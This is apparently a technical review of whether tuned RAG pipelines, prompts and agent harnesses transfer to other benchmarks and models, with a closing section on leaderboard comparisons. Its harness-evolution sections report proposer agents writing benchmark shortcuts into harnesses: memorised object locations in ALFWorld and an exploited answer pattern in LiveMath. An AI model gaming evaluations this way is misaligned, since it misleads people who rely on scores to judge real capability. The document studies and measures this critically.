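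The generator mattered most. The table gives each generator's average score, on a scale of 0 to 100, over all the configurations that used it. In the first three columns, another language model judged whether the answers were correct. The last three show *token recall*, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the generated answer.

| Dataset | Llama, judge | Mistral, judge | Granite, judge | Llama, recall | Mistral, recall | Granite, recall |
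|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIArxiv (machine-learning papers) | 53 | 45 | 43 | 48 | 62 | 59 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 53 | 50 | 45 | 52 | 59 | 61 |
| ClapNQ (Wikipedia, long answers) | 54 | 51 | 48 | 43 | 53 | 57 |
| MiniWiki (Wikipedia, short answers) | 49 | 47 | 36 | 62 | 80 | 84 |
| WatsonxQA (product documentation) | 70 | 60 | 59 | 78 | 78 | 83 |

The judge rated Llama best on all five datasets, so a builder could have chosen it using any one of them and kept it for the others. By token recall, Llama was last or tied for last on all five. Switching metrics on one dataset changed the best generator more reliably than switching datasets did.

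The prompts may explain part of this reversal. Orbach and colleagues gave each generator its own prompt, telling Llama to use no more than 150 words and Granite to give a detailed answer. A longer answer is more likely to include the reference words, and token recall doesn't penalise extra words. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the generator from the effect of answer length.

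The best choice for the other settings varied more between datasets but usually mattered less. For example, the judge's average score was highest with 10 chunks on AIArxiv and with 3 on WatsonxQA, but the gap between the best and worst number of chunks was only about two or three points. The embedding model made a larger difference on ClapNQ, where the weakest one scored about four points below the best, but that model was marginally the best on MiniWiki.

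Because the generator matters most, a fresh search also needs to try only a few configurations. Orbach and colleagues matched a full search of all 162 configurations by trying about 10, even when they picked them at random. With three generators, 10 random configurations include the best generator at least 98% of the time.

### Tuning on a sample of the questions

Orbach and colleagues also repeated the search on BioASQ and ClapNQ with 100 of the 1,000 development questions. On BioASQ, the test score barely changed. On ClapNQ, random search and a form of Bayesian optimisation found worse configurations, while the judge's scores fell only moderately for a search that chose the generator first.

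The document collections had also been shrunk, with nine irrelevant documents kept for each relevant one. This left about a quarter of the documents for BioASQ but only 1,000 of nearly 179,000 for ClapNQ. Finding the right passage among 1,000 documents is much easier, so a weak retriever can look adequate. The poor choices on ClapNQ may therefore come from the smaller collection rather than the smaller number of questions. Sampling only the questions would avoid this problem but give up most of the saving on indexing.

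In *RAISE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents, and varied only the number of questions, from 20 to 5,000. With 20 questions, the results of a search depended heavily on the random seed. They became more stable at about 100 to 200 questions and improved little after that.

### Search methods that win on one dataset

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues compared 13 search methods on seven datasets, with 100 questions per dataset. They let each method try 30 configurations and ran it with three random seeds. Six methods came first on at least one dataset. The method with the best average rank, which tunes one setting at a time, never came first.

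They conclude that performance depends strongly on the task. The changes of winner are weak evidence for this, because the top two methods were never more than 0.8 points apart and scores varied between seeds by about that much or more. The regret, meaning how far an imported method scores below the dataset's own best method, is more informative. In their results, using the winner from one dataset on the other six gives an average regret of 1.4 to 3.8 points, depending on which dataset the method came from. The largest single regret is 9.4 points, for using the winner on the web-search benchmark MS MARCO on HotpotQA. The method with the best average rank has an average regret of only 0.9 points, but identifying it required results from all seven datasets.

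The useful components also differed. The number of retrieved chunks mattered most on HotpotQA, while rewriting the question and trimming the retrieved text mattered more on TriviaQA, which has long documents. Several quite different configurations may still do almost equally well on one dataset. *AutoRAG-HP* (2024) reports this for retrieval settings and calls it "search space degeneracy".

### Components that recur among winners

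If the exact winning pipeline is unstable, a builder might look for parts that many winning pipelines share. *RAGSmith* (Kartal, Kose and colleagues, 2025) searched among 46,080 possible pipelines for each of six subjects: mathematics, law, finance, medicine, the defence industry and computer science. It tried about 100 pipelines per subject, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best pipelines so far.

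| Component | Winners that include it |
|---|---|
| Search by meaning alone | 6 of 6 |
| Reviewing and revising the answer | 6 of 6 |
| Some form of reranking | 6 of 6 |
| Adding nearby or related text to the retrieved chunks | 6 of 6 |
| Searching with several versions of the question | 4 of 6 |
| Moving the most relevant chunks to the start and end of the prompt | 4 of 6 |
| Adding headings to the chunks before embedding | 1 of 6 |
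| Compressing the retrieved text | 0 of 6 |

Kartal and colleagues call the search by meaning and the revision step a robust backbone. This combination is a reasonable starting point for another search over pipelines, but the six winners are not independent evidence, because all the documents came from Wikipedia and all the pipelines used the same language model. The listed settings also include a single random seed. If all six searches used it, they started from the same 16 pipelines, which would make their winners more alike.

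The explanations for the differences are less convincing. Kartal and colleagues suggest that subjects with more chunks per article need a more elaborate reranker. But the best configuration for computer science, which has the fewest chunks per article, used the elaborate reranker, while the best configurations for finance and law used the simpler one.

The winning pipelines scored between 1.2% and 6.9% higher than a plain retrieval system on the same 100 questions that guided the search. Choosing pipelines by their scores on those questions could inflate the scores enough to account for much of the smallest gains. A transfer test would run the law pipeline on the medical questions and compare its score with those of the medical winner and the plain system.

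### New questions from the same benchmark

A retrieval system can lose much of its tuned score on new questions from the same dataset. In *CDS4RAG*, Chen and Chen (2026) propose a method that alternates between tuning the retriever and the generator. They combined it with three standard optimisers, HEBO, BO and TPE, and tuned up to 12 settings on 100 questions at a time. They then tested the chosen configurations on an equal number of new questions from HotpotQA and BioASQ. The table gives the average F1 on HotpotQA over ten runs, with Qwen3-8B as the generator.

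| Search method | Tuning questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| HEBO | 62.2 | 48.5 |
| HEBO, alternating | 75.9 | 59.4 |
| BO | 47.5 | 35.9 |
| BO, alternating | 61.9 | 60.2 |
| TPE | 63.9 | 55.3 |
| TPE, alternating | 73.4 | 53.7 |

The two largest drops, of 16.5 and 19.7 points, are probably too big to come from selection inflation alone. Even for 100 equally good configurations with independent errors, the formula gives at most about 12 points at this score level. The new HotpotQA questions may have been harder. On BioASQ with the same generator, all six scores rose by one to three points, which suggests the new questions there were easier. Scoring one fixed default configuration on both sets of questions would show how much their difficulty differed.

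Comparing methods on the same new questions avoids this problem. Alternating beat the plain optimiser in 9 of 12 comparisons, across both datasets and two generators. It had also won 9 of 12 on the tuning questions, but only one of its three losses was in the same comparison both times. In one comparison using TPE, it led by 9.5 points on the tuning questions but trailed by 1.6 on the new ones. Chen and Chen's claim that their variants "consistently outperform" the plain optimisers on new questions is therefore too strong, although the variants still do better on average.

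### Prompts on other datasets

Prompts for image classifiers can be lists of numbers that training adjusts directly, instead of words. Researchers often test whether these prompts transfer, usually by training one on ImageNet and applying it unchanged to ten other image datasets. *SAMPLe* (2026) reports that an older method, CoOp, averages 63.88% accuracy in this test. Training the same kind of prompt with SAMPLe's optimiser raises the average to 65.85%. For a stronger method, MaPLe, the average rises from 66.30% to 67.14%.

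In *Modular Prompt Learning Improves Vision-Language Models* (2025), the best method trained on ImageNet averages 66.25% on the other datasets. All the methods did worse there than when they were trained on some classes of a dataset and tested on its remaining classes, which the paper attributes to the larger difference between training and test data. These averages show which method transfers best, but measuring how much of the gain on ImageNet carries over to the other datasets would also require the score of an untuned prompt on every dataset.

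*TRPrompt* (2025) tests transfer with prompts made of words. It trains a language model on one mathematics dataset to write a prompt for each question, then applies that model to other datasets. On MATH, a set of competition problems, TRPrompt had higher accuracy than two competing methods after training on either GSM8K or GSMHard, which contain school-level word problems. This is evidence that the skill of writing prompts can carry over to harder problems, but all three datasets require worked answers in mathematics. The result doesn't show that a single tuned prompt would help with, say, legal questions.

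### Prompts on other models

Several recent experiments keep the dataset the same and change the model. They can detect prompt wording that suits only one model, but they can't show whether the wording would work on another dataset.

- *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) moves prompts from three vision-language models to a fourth. A prompt tuned directly on the fourth model by the same method averages 75.0% over eight benchmarks, and one tuned there by a competing method averages 70.3%. The imported prompts beat the competitor by 1.2 to 2.8 points, so they keep between a quarter and 60% of the 4.7-point advantage.
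- *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) tunes prompts for five reasoning tasks on one model and tests them on two others. The gains are generally smaller there, and in a few cases the tuned prompt does worse than the original.
- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tests 49 transfers between models on 559 chess puzzles. Average accuracy rises in 31 cases, falls in 16 and stays the same in two.

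A model can do better with a prompt tuned on another model than with its own. In *PMPO* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 80.0% of a set of navigation problems with its own tuned prompt and 86.0% with one tuned on a 32-billion-parameter model. But a half-billion-parameter model fell from 58.0% with its own prompt to 46.4% with the Llama model's. The paper suggests that small models struggle to follow long or complex instructions.

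### Advice about the task and wording for one answer format

A tuned prompt can raise a score without making the answers any more correct. Suppose the reference answer is "linezolid" and the system writes "The drug was linezolid". All of the reference answer appears, so token recall is 100%. But only one of the four words matches, so precision is 25% and F1 is 40%. Telling the model to give only the name raises F1 to 100%, although the longer answer was already correct. On a dataset whose reference answers are full paragraphs, the same instruction would lower the score.

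A builder can separate the two effects by testing the prompt's task advice on its own, in addition to the earlier format-only test. In a hypothetical example, benchmark A is multiple-choice and benchmark B asks for short written answers. The advice is to check every condition in the question, and the format instruction is to reply with a single letter.

| Prompt | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
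| Default | 60 | 50 |
| Default with advice | 63 | 53 |
| Default with format instruction | 68 | 46 |
| Default with both | 71 | 49 |

Only part of the tuned prompt transfers from A to B. The advice raises the score by three points on both benchmarks, but the format instruction raises it by eight points on A and lowers it by four on B. The full prompt therefore gains 11 points on A and loses one on B. The builder should keep the advice and write a new format instruction for B.

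The two parts may interact in real prompts, so the test needs all four rows. Some sentences, such as "Think step by step and end with the answer", change both how the model works and what the scoring program reads. For those, the builder can keep the questions the same and change only the required format. If the gain disappears, it came from the format.

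## Do agent harnesses tuned on one benchmark work on another?

Harnesses tuned on one benchmark sometimes work on another, but the gain is usually smaller than on the benchmark used for tuning, and the new harness can be worse than the one it replaced. Most of the clear successes come from teams testing their own methods, while researchers without a method to promote have reported weaker or more mixed results.

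### How a program revises a harness

Developers used to improve harnesses mainly by hand. They read the records of failed runs, worked out what had gone wrong, and changed a prompt or added a tool. In *harness evolution*, a language-model agent called the *proposer* does this work in a loop:

1. Run the agent on a set of search tasks and save a full record of each run.
2. Score the runs with the benchmark's own tests.
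3. Give the records and scores to the proposer, which looks for causes of failure and edits the harness.
4. Run the edited harness and repeat.
5. Keep the version with the highest score.

The language model that carries out the tasks stays the same throughout. Meta-Harness, a 2026 method that several later studies use for comparison, has a coding agent as its proposer. This agent can read the code, scores and records of every earlier version.

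Such a search can fit a benchmark much more closely than choosing among a few fixed configurations, which uses only a few bits of information from the test answers. A proposer can read what happened on every task and write hundreds of lines in response, and those lines can include memorised answers, rules for recognising one kind of question, and hints that help with a single task.

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from running Meta-Harness on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. For a very small language model, the harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and included a table of likely locations for 47 kinds of object. The harness solved every search task without calling the language model.

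### No average gain on 34 held-out terminal tasks

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an evolved harness helps on tasks that the search hasn't used. The study split the 89 computer-terminal tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of TerminalBench-2, into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. The starting harness gave the model only a command-line tool. The search used Agentic Harness Engineering without its usual step of looking up existing harnesses for the benchmark.

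The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

| Model | Starting harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| Average | 63.2 | 63.2 |

The simpler reading of this result is that the search found little of value, though Wang and colleagues take it as a sign of severe overfitting. When they searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, the evolved harness raised the average single-attempt score only from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there was little gain to lose.

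The held-out test is also too small to detect a modest improvement. Running 34 tasks twice with each of three models gives 204 pairs of runs. If the two harnesses gave different results in a fifth of these pairs, the standard error of the difference would be about three points, even if the runs were independent. The experiment is good evidence against a gain of ten points, but not against a gain of three.

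### Spending the same effort on more attempts

Harness evolution requires many runs of the agent, so Wang and colleagues also tested how well the starting harness performs with the same number of runs. They gave each method five attempts or rounds per task. *Parallel sampling* makes the attempts separately and picks one. *Sequential refinement* makes them one after another and passes a summary of each to the next. They also tried *harness scaling*, which revises the harness separately for every task.

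The table gives average scores for the three models on all 89 tasks. The model had to judge its own work in the first column of scores, while the methods in the other two could use the benchmark's tests as feedback.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, single-attempt score | With tests, solved in any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting harness | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
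| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Parallel sampling's 12-point lead over harness evolution in the middle column is misleading because only parallel sampling's score there counts a task as solved if any of five attempts passed the tests. The last column is a fairer comparison, and parallel sampling leads by three points there. Without tests, parallel sampling scored about four points higher than a single attempt, and harness evolution scored slightly lower than one.

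Repeated attempts multiply the compute needed for every future task and require a way to tell which attempt succeeded. An evolved harness needs only one search, so it could be the better choice if it worked on future tasks. The flat held-out result therefore weakens the case for evolving harnesses more than the comparison with parallel sampling does.

Wang and colleagues suggest that harness changes may add little on Terminal-Bench, because a command line and a basic prompt are already enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve. They got much better results on games that models still found hard and gave detailed feedback. ARC-AGI-3 consists of visual games whose rules the player must discover. On its 25 public games, an agent that could revise its harness while playing averaged 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 43.3 for sequential refinement with a fixed harness. With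 GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. Nearly half of the gain with Claude came from letting the agent revise its memory, and the rest came from new tools and written skills. On five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the gains were 6.4 and 3.9 points.

In each of these games, the agent adapted its harness to that game alone. Fitting a single task closely helps there, so the results don't show whether the harness would transfer to another task.

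### Rescued failures and broken successes

A new harness can solve tasks that the old one failed and fail tasks that the old one solved. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, separate these two effects. Write p for the old harness's success rate, r for the share of its failures that the new harness rescues, and q for the share of its successes that the new harness breaks. Then

net change = (1 − p)r − pq.

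Suppose the old harness solves a fraction p of tasks, and the new one fails a fraction q of those tasks but solves a fraction r of the rest. The new harness is better only if q is less than r(1 − p)/p. This means q must be less than r if the old harness succeeds half the time, and less than r/9 if it succeeds 90% of the time.

Xia and colleagues ran Meta-Harness on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where it gained 2.0 points. They then tested the result on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks from entirely different software projects. The success rate fell from 73.2% to 69.0%. The new harness had rescued 12.7% of all runs and broken 16.8%. Since 26.8% of the runs had failed with the old harness and 73.2% had succeeded,

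r = 12.7 / 26.8 = 47%,

q = 16.8 / 73.2 = 23%,

net change = 0.268 × 0.47 − 0.732 × 0.23, or about −4 points.

At this rescue rate, the new harness had to break fewer than 17% of the old harness's successes to raise the overall success rate. If the old harness had succeeded on 30% of runs, the same r and q would have produced a gain of about 26 points.

The new harness may not have caused all of the breakage. Agents succeed and fail partly by chance, so two runs of the same harness would also show some apparent rescues and breakages. If every task had a 73% chance of success, rerunning the old harness would seem to rescue about 20% of all runs and break another 20%. How researchers pair the runs affects r and q but not the net change. This was also a limited test of Meta-Harness, because Xia and colleagues evaluated only one new version of the harness.

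Their own method, TransHarness, is meant to leave successful runs alone. It compares a successful and a failed run of the same task, then turns the difference into advice that appears only when a certain condition is met. For example, when the agent's own checks pass, the harness may prompt it to consider whether they cover every requirement. TransHarness drops advice that would have appeared in nearly all past runs, or more often in successful runs than in failed ones. A language model then rejects advice that depends on the solution to the original task.

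TransHarness, built from the same SWE-bench Pro tasks, raised the DeepSWE score from 73.2% to 76.4%. It turned 13.0% of all runs from failures into successes, only slightly more than Meta-Harness, but turned just 9.7% from successes into failures. When Xia and colleagues rewrote its advice as instructions to make a particular correction instead of prompts to check something, the score fell to 65.5%, well below the starting harness's 73.2%.

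TransHarness improved the score in all 12 main comparisons, which covered three models, two benchmarks and two harnesses per benchmark, with gains of 1.1 to 7.9 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is −2.4 to 8.8 points for the DeepSWE result above and −1.1 to 12.4 points for the highest Terminal-Bench score, which rose from 89.9% to 95.5%. Neither result is conclusive alone, and the 12 comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same tasks, but a method with no real benefit would be unlikely to improve the score every time.

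The number of tasks used to build a harness may also matter. Versions of TransHarness built from 25 or 50 tasks scored below the starting harness on DeepSWE, while those built from 75 and 100 tasks scored above it. Xia and colleagues used a somewhat different procedure for the 100-task version, so the number of tasks may not explain the whole trend.

### Transfer in both directions between two security benchmarks

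*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) tuned harnesses on each of two secure-programming benchmarks, BaxBench and SecRepoBench, and tested them on the other. BaxBench tasks involve writing the server side of web applications, and SecRepoBench tasks involve writing code inside existing software projects. The table gives the percentage of tasks where the code both worked and resisted the benchmark's attacks.

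| Tuned on → tested on | Starting harness | Meta-Harness | Harmony Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecRepoBench → BaxBench | 42.9 | 39.3 | 57.1 |
| BaxBench → SecRepoBench | 46.7 | 36.7 | 70.0 |

Tuning Harmony Harness directly on SecRepoBench gave a score of 76.7%. The harness tuned on BaxBench scored 6.7 points lower, a gap called transfer regret, and kept 78% of the gain from direct tuning.

Harmony Harness stores the general parts of a harness separately from the parts written for one benchmark, and loads only the general parts on a new benchmark. Yu and colleagues credit this separation for the successful transfer. This is plausible, but the method also differs from Meta-Harness in other ways. For example, it maintains several harnesses with different balances between working code and secure code, instead of looking for a single best one.

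The tests were small, with 28 tasks from BaxBench and 30 from SecRepoBench. Harmony Harness's gains correspond to four and seven tasks, and Meta-Harness's losses to one and three. A larger test supports the positive result. On the 357 problems of CWEval, which each ask for a single function, the harness tuned on BaxBench raised the share of answers that were both working and secure by 14.3 points, but the share of working answers, secure or not, fell by 2.0 points. All three benchmarks reward secure code, so checking for security flaws in general would help on each. These tests don't show whether the harness would also help with ordinary programming.

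### DarwinX and MemoHarness

In *DarwinX*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) evolved the harness of Monet, an agent made by their employer, Salesforce. DarwinX keeps many versions of a harness and tries to merge those that solve different tasks. It accepts an edit only if the total gain is positive and the losses on tasks already solved stay below a limit. The table shows success rates for four tests.

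| Tuned on | Tested on | Comparison score | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | The same 89 tasks | 75.5 (starting harness) | 83.2 |
| 94 TerminalWorld tasks | 41 other TerminalWorld tasks | 61.0 (starting harness) | 68.3 |
| 300 artificial browser tasks | 1,260 WebArena-Infinity tasks | 43.5 (starting harness) | 93.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks | 80.8 (a different harness) | 84.2 |

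Only the last row tests a harness on a different benchmark, and it compares evolved Monet with another harness rather than with Monet before evolution, so we can't tell how much of the 3.4-point difference came from evolution. The comparison in the first row may also be slightly unequal, because Zhang and colleagues list the starting harness at the model's default reasoning effort and the evolved one at high effort.

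On TerminalWorld, the training score rose from 50.5% to 100%, but the held-out gain was only three tasks out of 41, which could easily be chance. The browser gain is far too large to be chance, but the artificial tasks came from descriptions of the same ten applications that appear in the test. Monet was also originally a coding agent with little preparation for browser work. The evolved harness scored 49.5 points higher than its own starting point and 6.9 points higher than an established browser harness using the same model, which scored 86.1%.

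*MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a general harness with adjustments for each new task, based on records of similar past tasks. On Terminal-Bench, its agent solved 80.6% of the tasks, compared with 72.2% for Codex, the best of four existing harnesses the researchers ran. Some of the existing harnesses were complete products, and the researchers couldn't match all their settings, so the MemoHarness design may not account for the whole difference.

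Huang and colleagues also tested the harness on six other benchmark suites without retuning it. It improved results on some but not all, which they describe as "selective, not uniform" transfer. Across other language models, the harness raised the average success rate by 9.8 points.

### Why held-out tasks can miss overfitting

Held-out tasks can't show that a harness has been fitted to a pattern that runs through the whole benchmark, as in the earlier example of questions written mostly from abstracts. Ding and colleagues found such a pattern in LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice questions about research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option stated that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proved. This option was the right answer all 21 times.

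All three search methods tested found the pattern and added it to the harness. With the smallest model, the Meta-Harness version correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that contained this option, but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall held-out score of 60% therefore mostly measures how often the pattern occurs.

ALFWorld had the same problem. Most evolved harnesses gained almost as much on held-out games as on the search games, because the held-out games used the same fixed phrases and similar object locations. Some held-out games even involved types of chore missing from the search set. Ding and colleagues suspect that the proposer, a much stronger model than the one playing, had learned about the benchmark in training and wrote that knowledge into the harness.

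To find out where a gain comes from, they run two extra versions of the agent. One uses the starting harness with as much computation per task as the evolved harness. The other uses the evolved harness with its known shortcuts disabled. In an invented example, the starting harness scores 50% and the evolved harness 70%. The starting harness scores 56% with the extra computation, and the evolved harness scores 61% without its shortcuts. The 20-point gain then splits into

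- 9 points from shortcuts (70 − 61),
- 6 points from extra computation (56 − 50),
- 5 points that may be a general improvement (61 − 56).

Ding and colleagues applied this analysis to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, 21 of which had a statistically significant gain on the search tasks. On average, shortcuts explained 54% of the gain and extra computation 14%, but the shares varied widely by benchmark. Shortcuts accounted for the largest share on ALFWorld and LiveMath, and extra computation for the largest share on CREATE, which rewards a large and varied set of answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, neither factor explained most of the gain, which may therefore be general.

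That remainder is only an upper limit. For two models on SWE-bench Verified, Ding and colleagues attributed the whole gain to it, yet the evolved harnesses did worse than the starting ones on held-out tasks. The researchers can disable only the shortcuts they notice, and they have to judge what counts as a shortcut. A table of where people keep household objects is a shortcut in a game that tests planning, but it might be useful to a real robot.

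### Validation scores that are too high

When a search produces many versions, the usual safeguard is to choose the final one using a separate validation set. In 16 comparisons with Meta-Harness, Ding and colleagues found that choosing by validation score instead of search score improved the held-out result in 10 and worsened it in 6.

In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) ran 180 searches, using five language models as proposers to improve simple agents on four benchmarks. The proposers saw detailed results for development tasks, only total scores for validation tasks, and nothing from the test tasks. In 115 of the 162 searches with a validation score, the final harness's test score was lower than the best validation score from the search.

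Selection inflation would produce this pattern, but so would test tasks that happened to be harder than the validation tasks. Ursekar and colleagues say their data can't distinguish the two explanations, and conclude only that the best visible score is too optimistic. Their caution is justified because all the searches on one benchmark used the same split, so a single test set that was harder by chance could affect about 40 searches.

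In one of their example searches, the last three edits only raised the number of attempts per question from three to six, which shows how a search can add computation to a harness unnoticed.

### Do the gains survive a second round?

A deployed agent may go through several rounds of tuning as its users bring new tasks. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested repeated tuning on hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. They compared Meta-Harness with GEPA, which here rewrites only the agent's prompt, and with RELAI-VCL, a method from their company. RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve, which amounts to keeping q low.

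Each method first had 200 runs to improve the agent on 12 tasks. The researchers then added 10 new tasks, tested the agent, and allowed another 200 runs on all 22. They ran each task twice in every final test.

They report transfer as the score on all 22 tasks after the first round, which mixes the new tasks with the 12 that guided the search. Subtracting the results for those 12 gives the scores on the new tasks alone.

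| Method | 12 search tasks, first round | 10 new tasks, before any tuning on them | All 22 tasks, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 62.5 | 50 | 56.8 |
| GEPA | 70.8 | 35 | 72.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6 | 70 | 59.1 |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2 | 65 | 77.3 |

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi conclude that RELAI-VCL transferred best, because it had the highest score across all 22 tasks. On the new tasks alone, Meta-Harness succeeded in 14 of 20 runs and RELAI-VCL in 13, a difference too small to favour either method.

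GEPA's drop on the new tasks is also only three runs out of 20, but its prompt is another reason to suspect overfitting. It grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round, and the added lines were lessons from particular tasks. Meta-Harness's edits in that round were general repairs, such as better handling of badly formed tool calls.

GEPA recovered in the second round, once the new tasks had become search tasks, while Meta-Harness lost four of its 30 successes in 44 runs and RELAI-VCL gained two. No unseen tasks were left by then, so the last column measures how well each method can fit a larger set of tasks and can't show whether the second round's gains would transfer. The idea of protecting existing successes fits the DeepSWE results, but this experiment is too small to confirm it.

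### Starting harness, model and author

Much of the disagreement between these studies probably comes from differences in the quality of their starting harnesses. Ursekar and colleagues repeated their searches from three starting points on each of two benchmarks. They report gains as a share of the possible improvement, and the table shows these gains converted to percentage points.

| Benchmark | Starting harness | Starting score | Average gain |
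|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Non-working stub | 0.0 | 31.0 |
| GAIA | OpenCode, an existing agent | 47.5 | 8.6 |
| GAIA | Research agent with tools | 59.6 | 0.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Non-working stub | 0.0 | 30.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Simple command-line loop | 24.1 | 10.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | OpenCode | 38.0 | 1.2 |

A search that starts from a poor harness can gain a lot by adding parts that most good harnesses already have. Those parts are the most likely to transfer, since nearly any agent benefits from working tools and a way to recover from errors. MemoHarness began with no tools, and Monet began without much preparation for browser tasks. TransHarness is more notable here because it reported gains with mature harnesses that already scored well.

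The strength of the language model matters in a similar way. A stronger model leaves fewer failures for a harness to fix and more successes for it to break, and some of the remaining failures may be impossible for any harness to fix. But a stronger model may also make better use of new tools or advice, so it isn't obvious whether a harness should help it more or less than a weaker one. On TerminalWorld, the DarwinX harness solved three more tasks than the starting harness with each of two models. In Ursekar and colleagues' experiments, harnesses usually kept only part of their gain when used with a different model. GAIA was the exception, because its non-working stub failed with every model, so any working harness was an improvement.

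Who ran the test also matters. TransHarness, Harmony Harness, DarwinX, MemoHarness and RELAI-VCL each reported good results for their own method. Several of these studies compared their method with Meta-Harness, which lost ground in all three tests that moved it to a different benchmark. Developers know how to get the best from their own method and may give a rival less time or a smaller search. They may also have revised their method after seeing earlier scores on the test benchmark, a form of adaptive reuse that freezing the final harness doesn't prevent.

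A more convincing comparison would come from a team with no method of its own. The team would start every search from the same strong harness, give each search the same number of runs, and test the results on a benchmark that none of the developers had used. It would also test the starting harness with extra attempts, as Wang and colleagues did, because that is the cheapest alternative and the one the methods' inventors have most often left out.

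## Can a leaderboard compare models that were tuned differently?

A leaderboard shows which submitted system scored highest, but it can't show which method is better unless the entrants followed the same tuning rule. Even then, the winner can depend on the rule. In a 2026 comparison of four training algorithms, one was best with up to five trials, another with a single configuration for all tasks, and a third with separate tuning for each task.

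### The number of trials can decide the winner

In an invented example, the builders of two methods try random configurations and keep the best. Method A's configurations have true accuracies that average 70%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Method B's average 66%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The benchmark measures every accuracy exactly, so measurement luck plays no part. If the accuracies are normally distributed, the expected best of N trials is the average plus m_N standard deviations, where m_N is the expected maximum used earlier for selection inflation.

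| Configurations tried | Best of method A | Best of method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 66.0 |
| 5 | 72.3 | 70.7 |
| 100 | 75.0 | 76.0 |

A wins when each method gets five tuning trials, but B wins when each gets 100, and the lead changes at about 27 trials. If one method gets 100 trials and the other gets only one, the method with 100 wins, by nine points if it is A and by six if it is B. A paper that proposes A and barely tunes B could therefore report a nine-point improvement over a method that is better when both are well tuned.

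These reversals would persist on fresh test items because B's best configuration really does score 76%, so they are not selection inflation. If a builder also tunes on the test set while rivals don't, selection inflation adds to the builder's advantage, as in the one-sided experiment by Fregonara and colleagues.

Equal numbers of trials don't guarantee equally good tuning. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide for practitioners, uses the term *nuisance hyperparameters* for settings that researchers must tune separately for each method to compare the methods fairly. The learning rate is usually one of them. Good values for two optimisers can differ by several orders of magnitude, so a shared learning rate can severely hurt one optimiser's performance. A method with seven such settings also needs more trials than one with three to search its options equally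 well.

### Reporting the expected best score for each budget

By 2019, several studies had found that unequal tuning explained part of the claimed progress. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) reviews this research. It cites Melis et al. (2018) and Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) for the finding that heavier tuning alone can produce improvements. It also cites studies that found supposedly leading methods were not clearly better than their competitors or even simple baselines, including Lucic et al. (2018) on image generators and Li and Talwalkar (2019) on the automatic design of neural networks.

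Their remedy is to report a curve instead of a single best score. The curve gives the expected best validation score for every number of trials n, up to the number N that the researchers actually ran. It needs no extra training, because the scores from one random search are enough to estimate it:

expected best of n = Σ v · (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ).

The sum runs over the observed scores v, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of the N trials that scored v or less. The best of n draws is at most v only if all n draws are at most v, so the share is raised to the power n.

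Suppose four trials score 60, 66, 70 and 72. For n = 2, the formula gives them weights of 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so the expected best of two is 69.5. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that this estimator is biased downward, because it can count the same trial twice. Averaging the higher score over the six pairs of different trials removes this bias and gives 70.3.

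Card and colleagues compared models at different tuning budgets on sentiment classification, with 50 random trials for each method. Logistic regression, a simple method, had the higher expected score for budgets of fewer than 10 trials, and a convolutional neural network did better with larger budgets. In a second test, they compared three ways of representing words and measured the budget in computing time. Simple word vectors were best for budgets under two hours. A pretrained network called ELMo, left unchanged, was best between about six hours and a day, and training ELMo further was best for much larger budgets, such as ten days. An earlier paper had recommended leaving ELMo unchanged, which was right for only part of this range.

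The curve assumes random search, so it doesn't describe manual tuning or Bayesian optimisation. It also can't predict results beyond N trials. Its validation scores are inflated because the same scores are used to select the best configuration. If researchers narrowed the search space in earlier experiments, the curve leaves out that effort and makes the method look easier to tune than it is.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

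On Chatbot Arena, people type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a rating for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could test several unreleased variants and publish only the score of the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic labs. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

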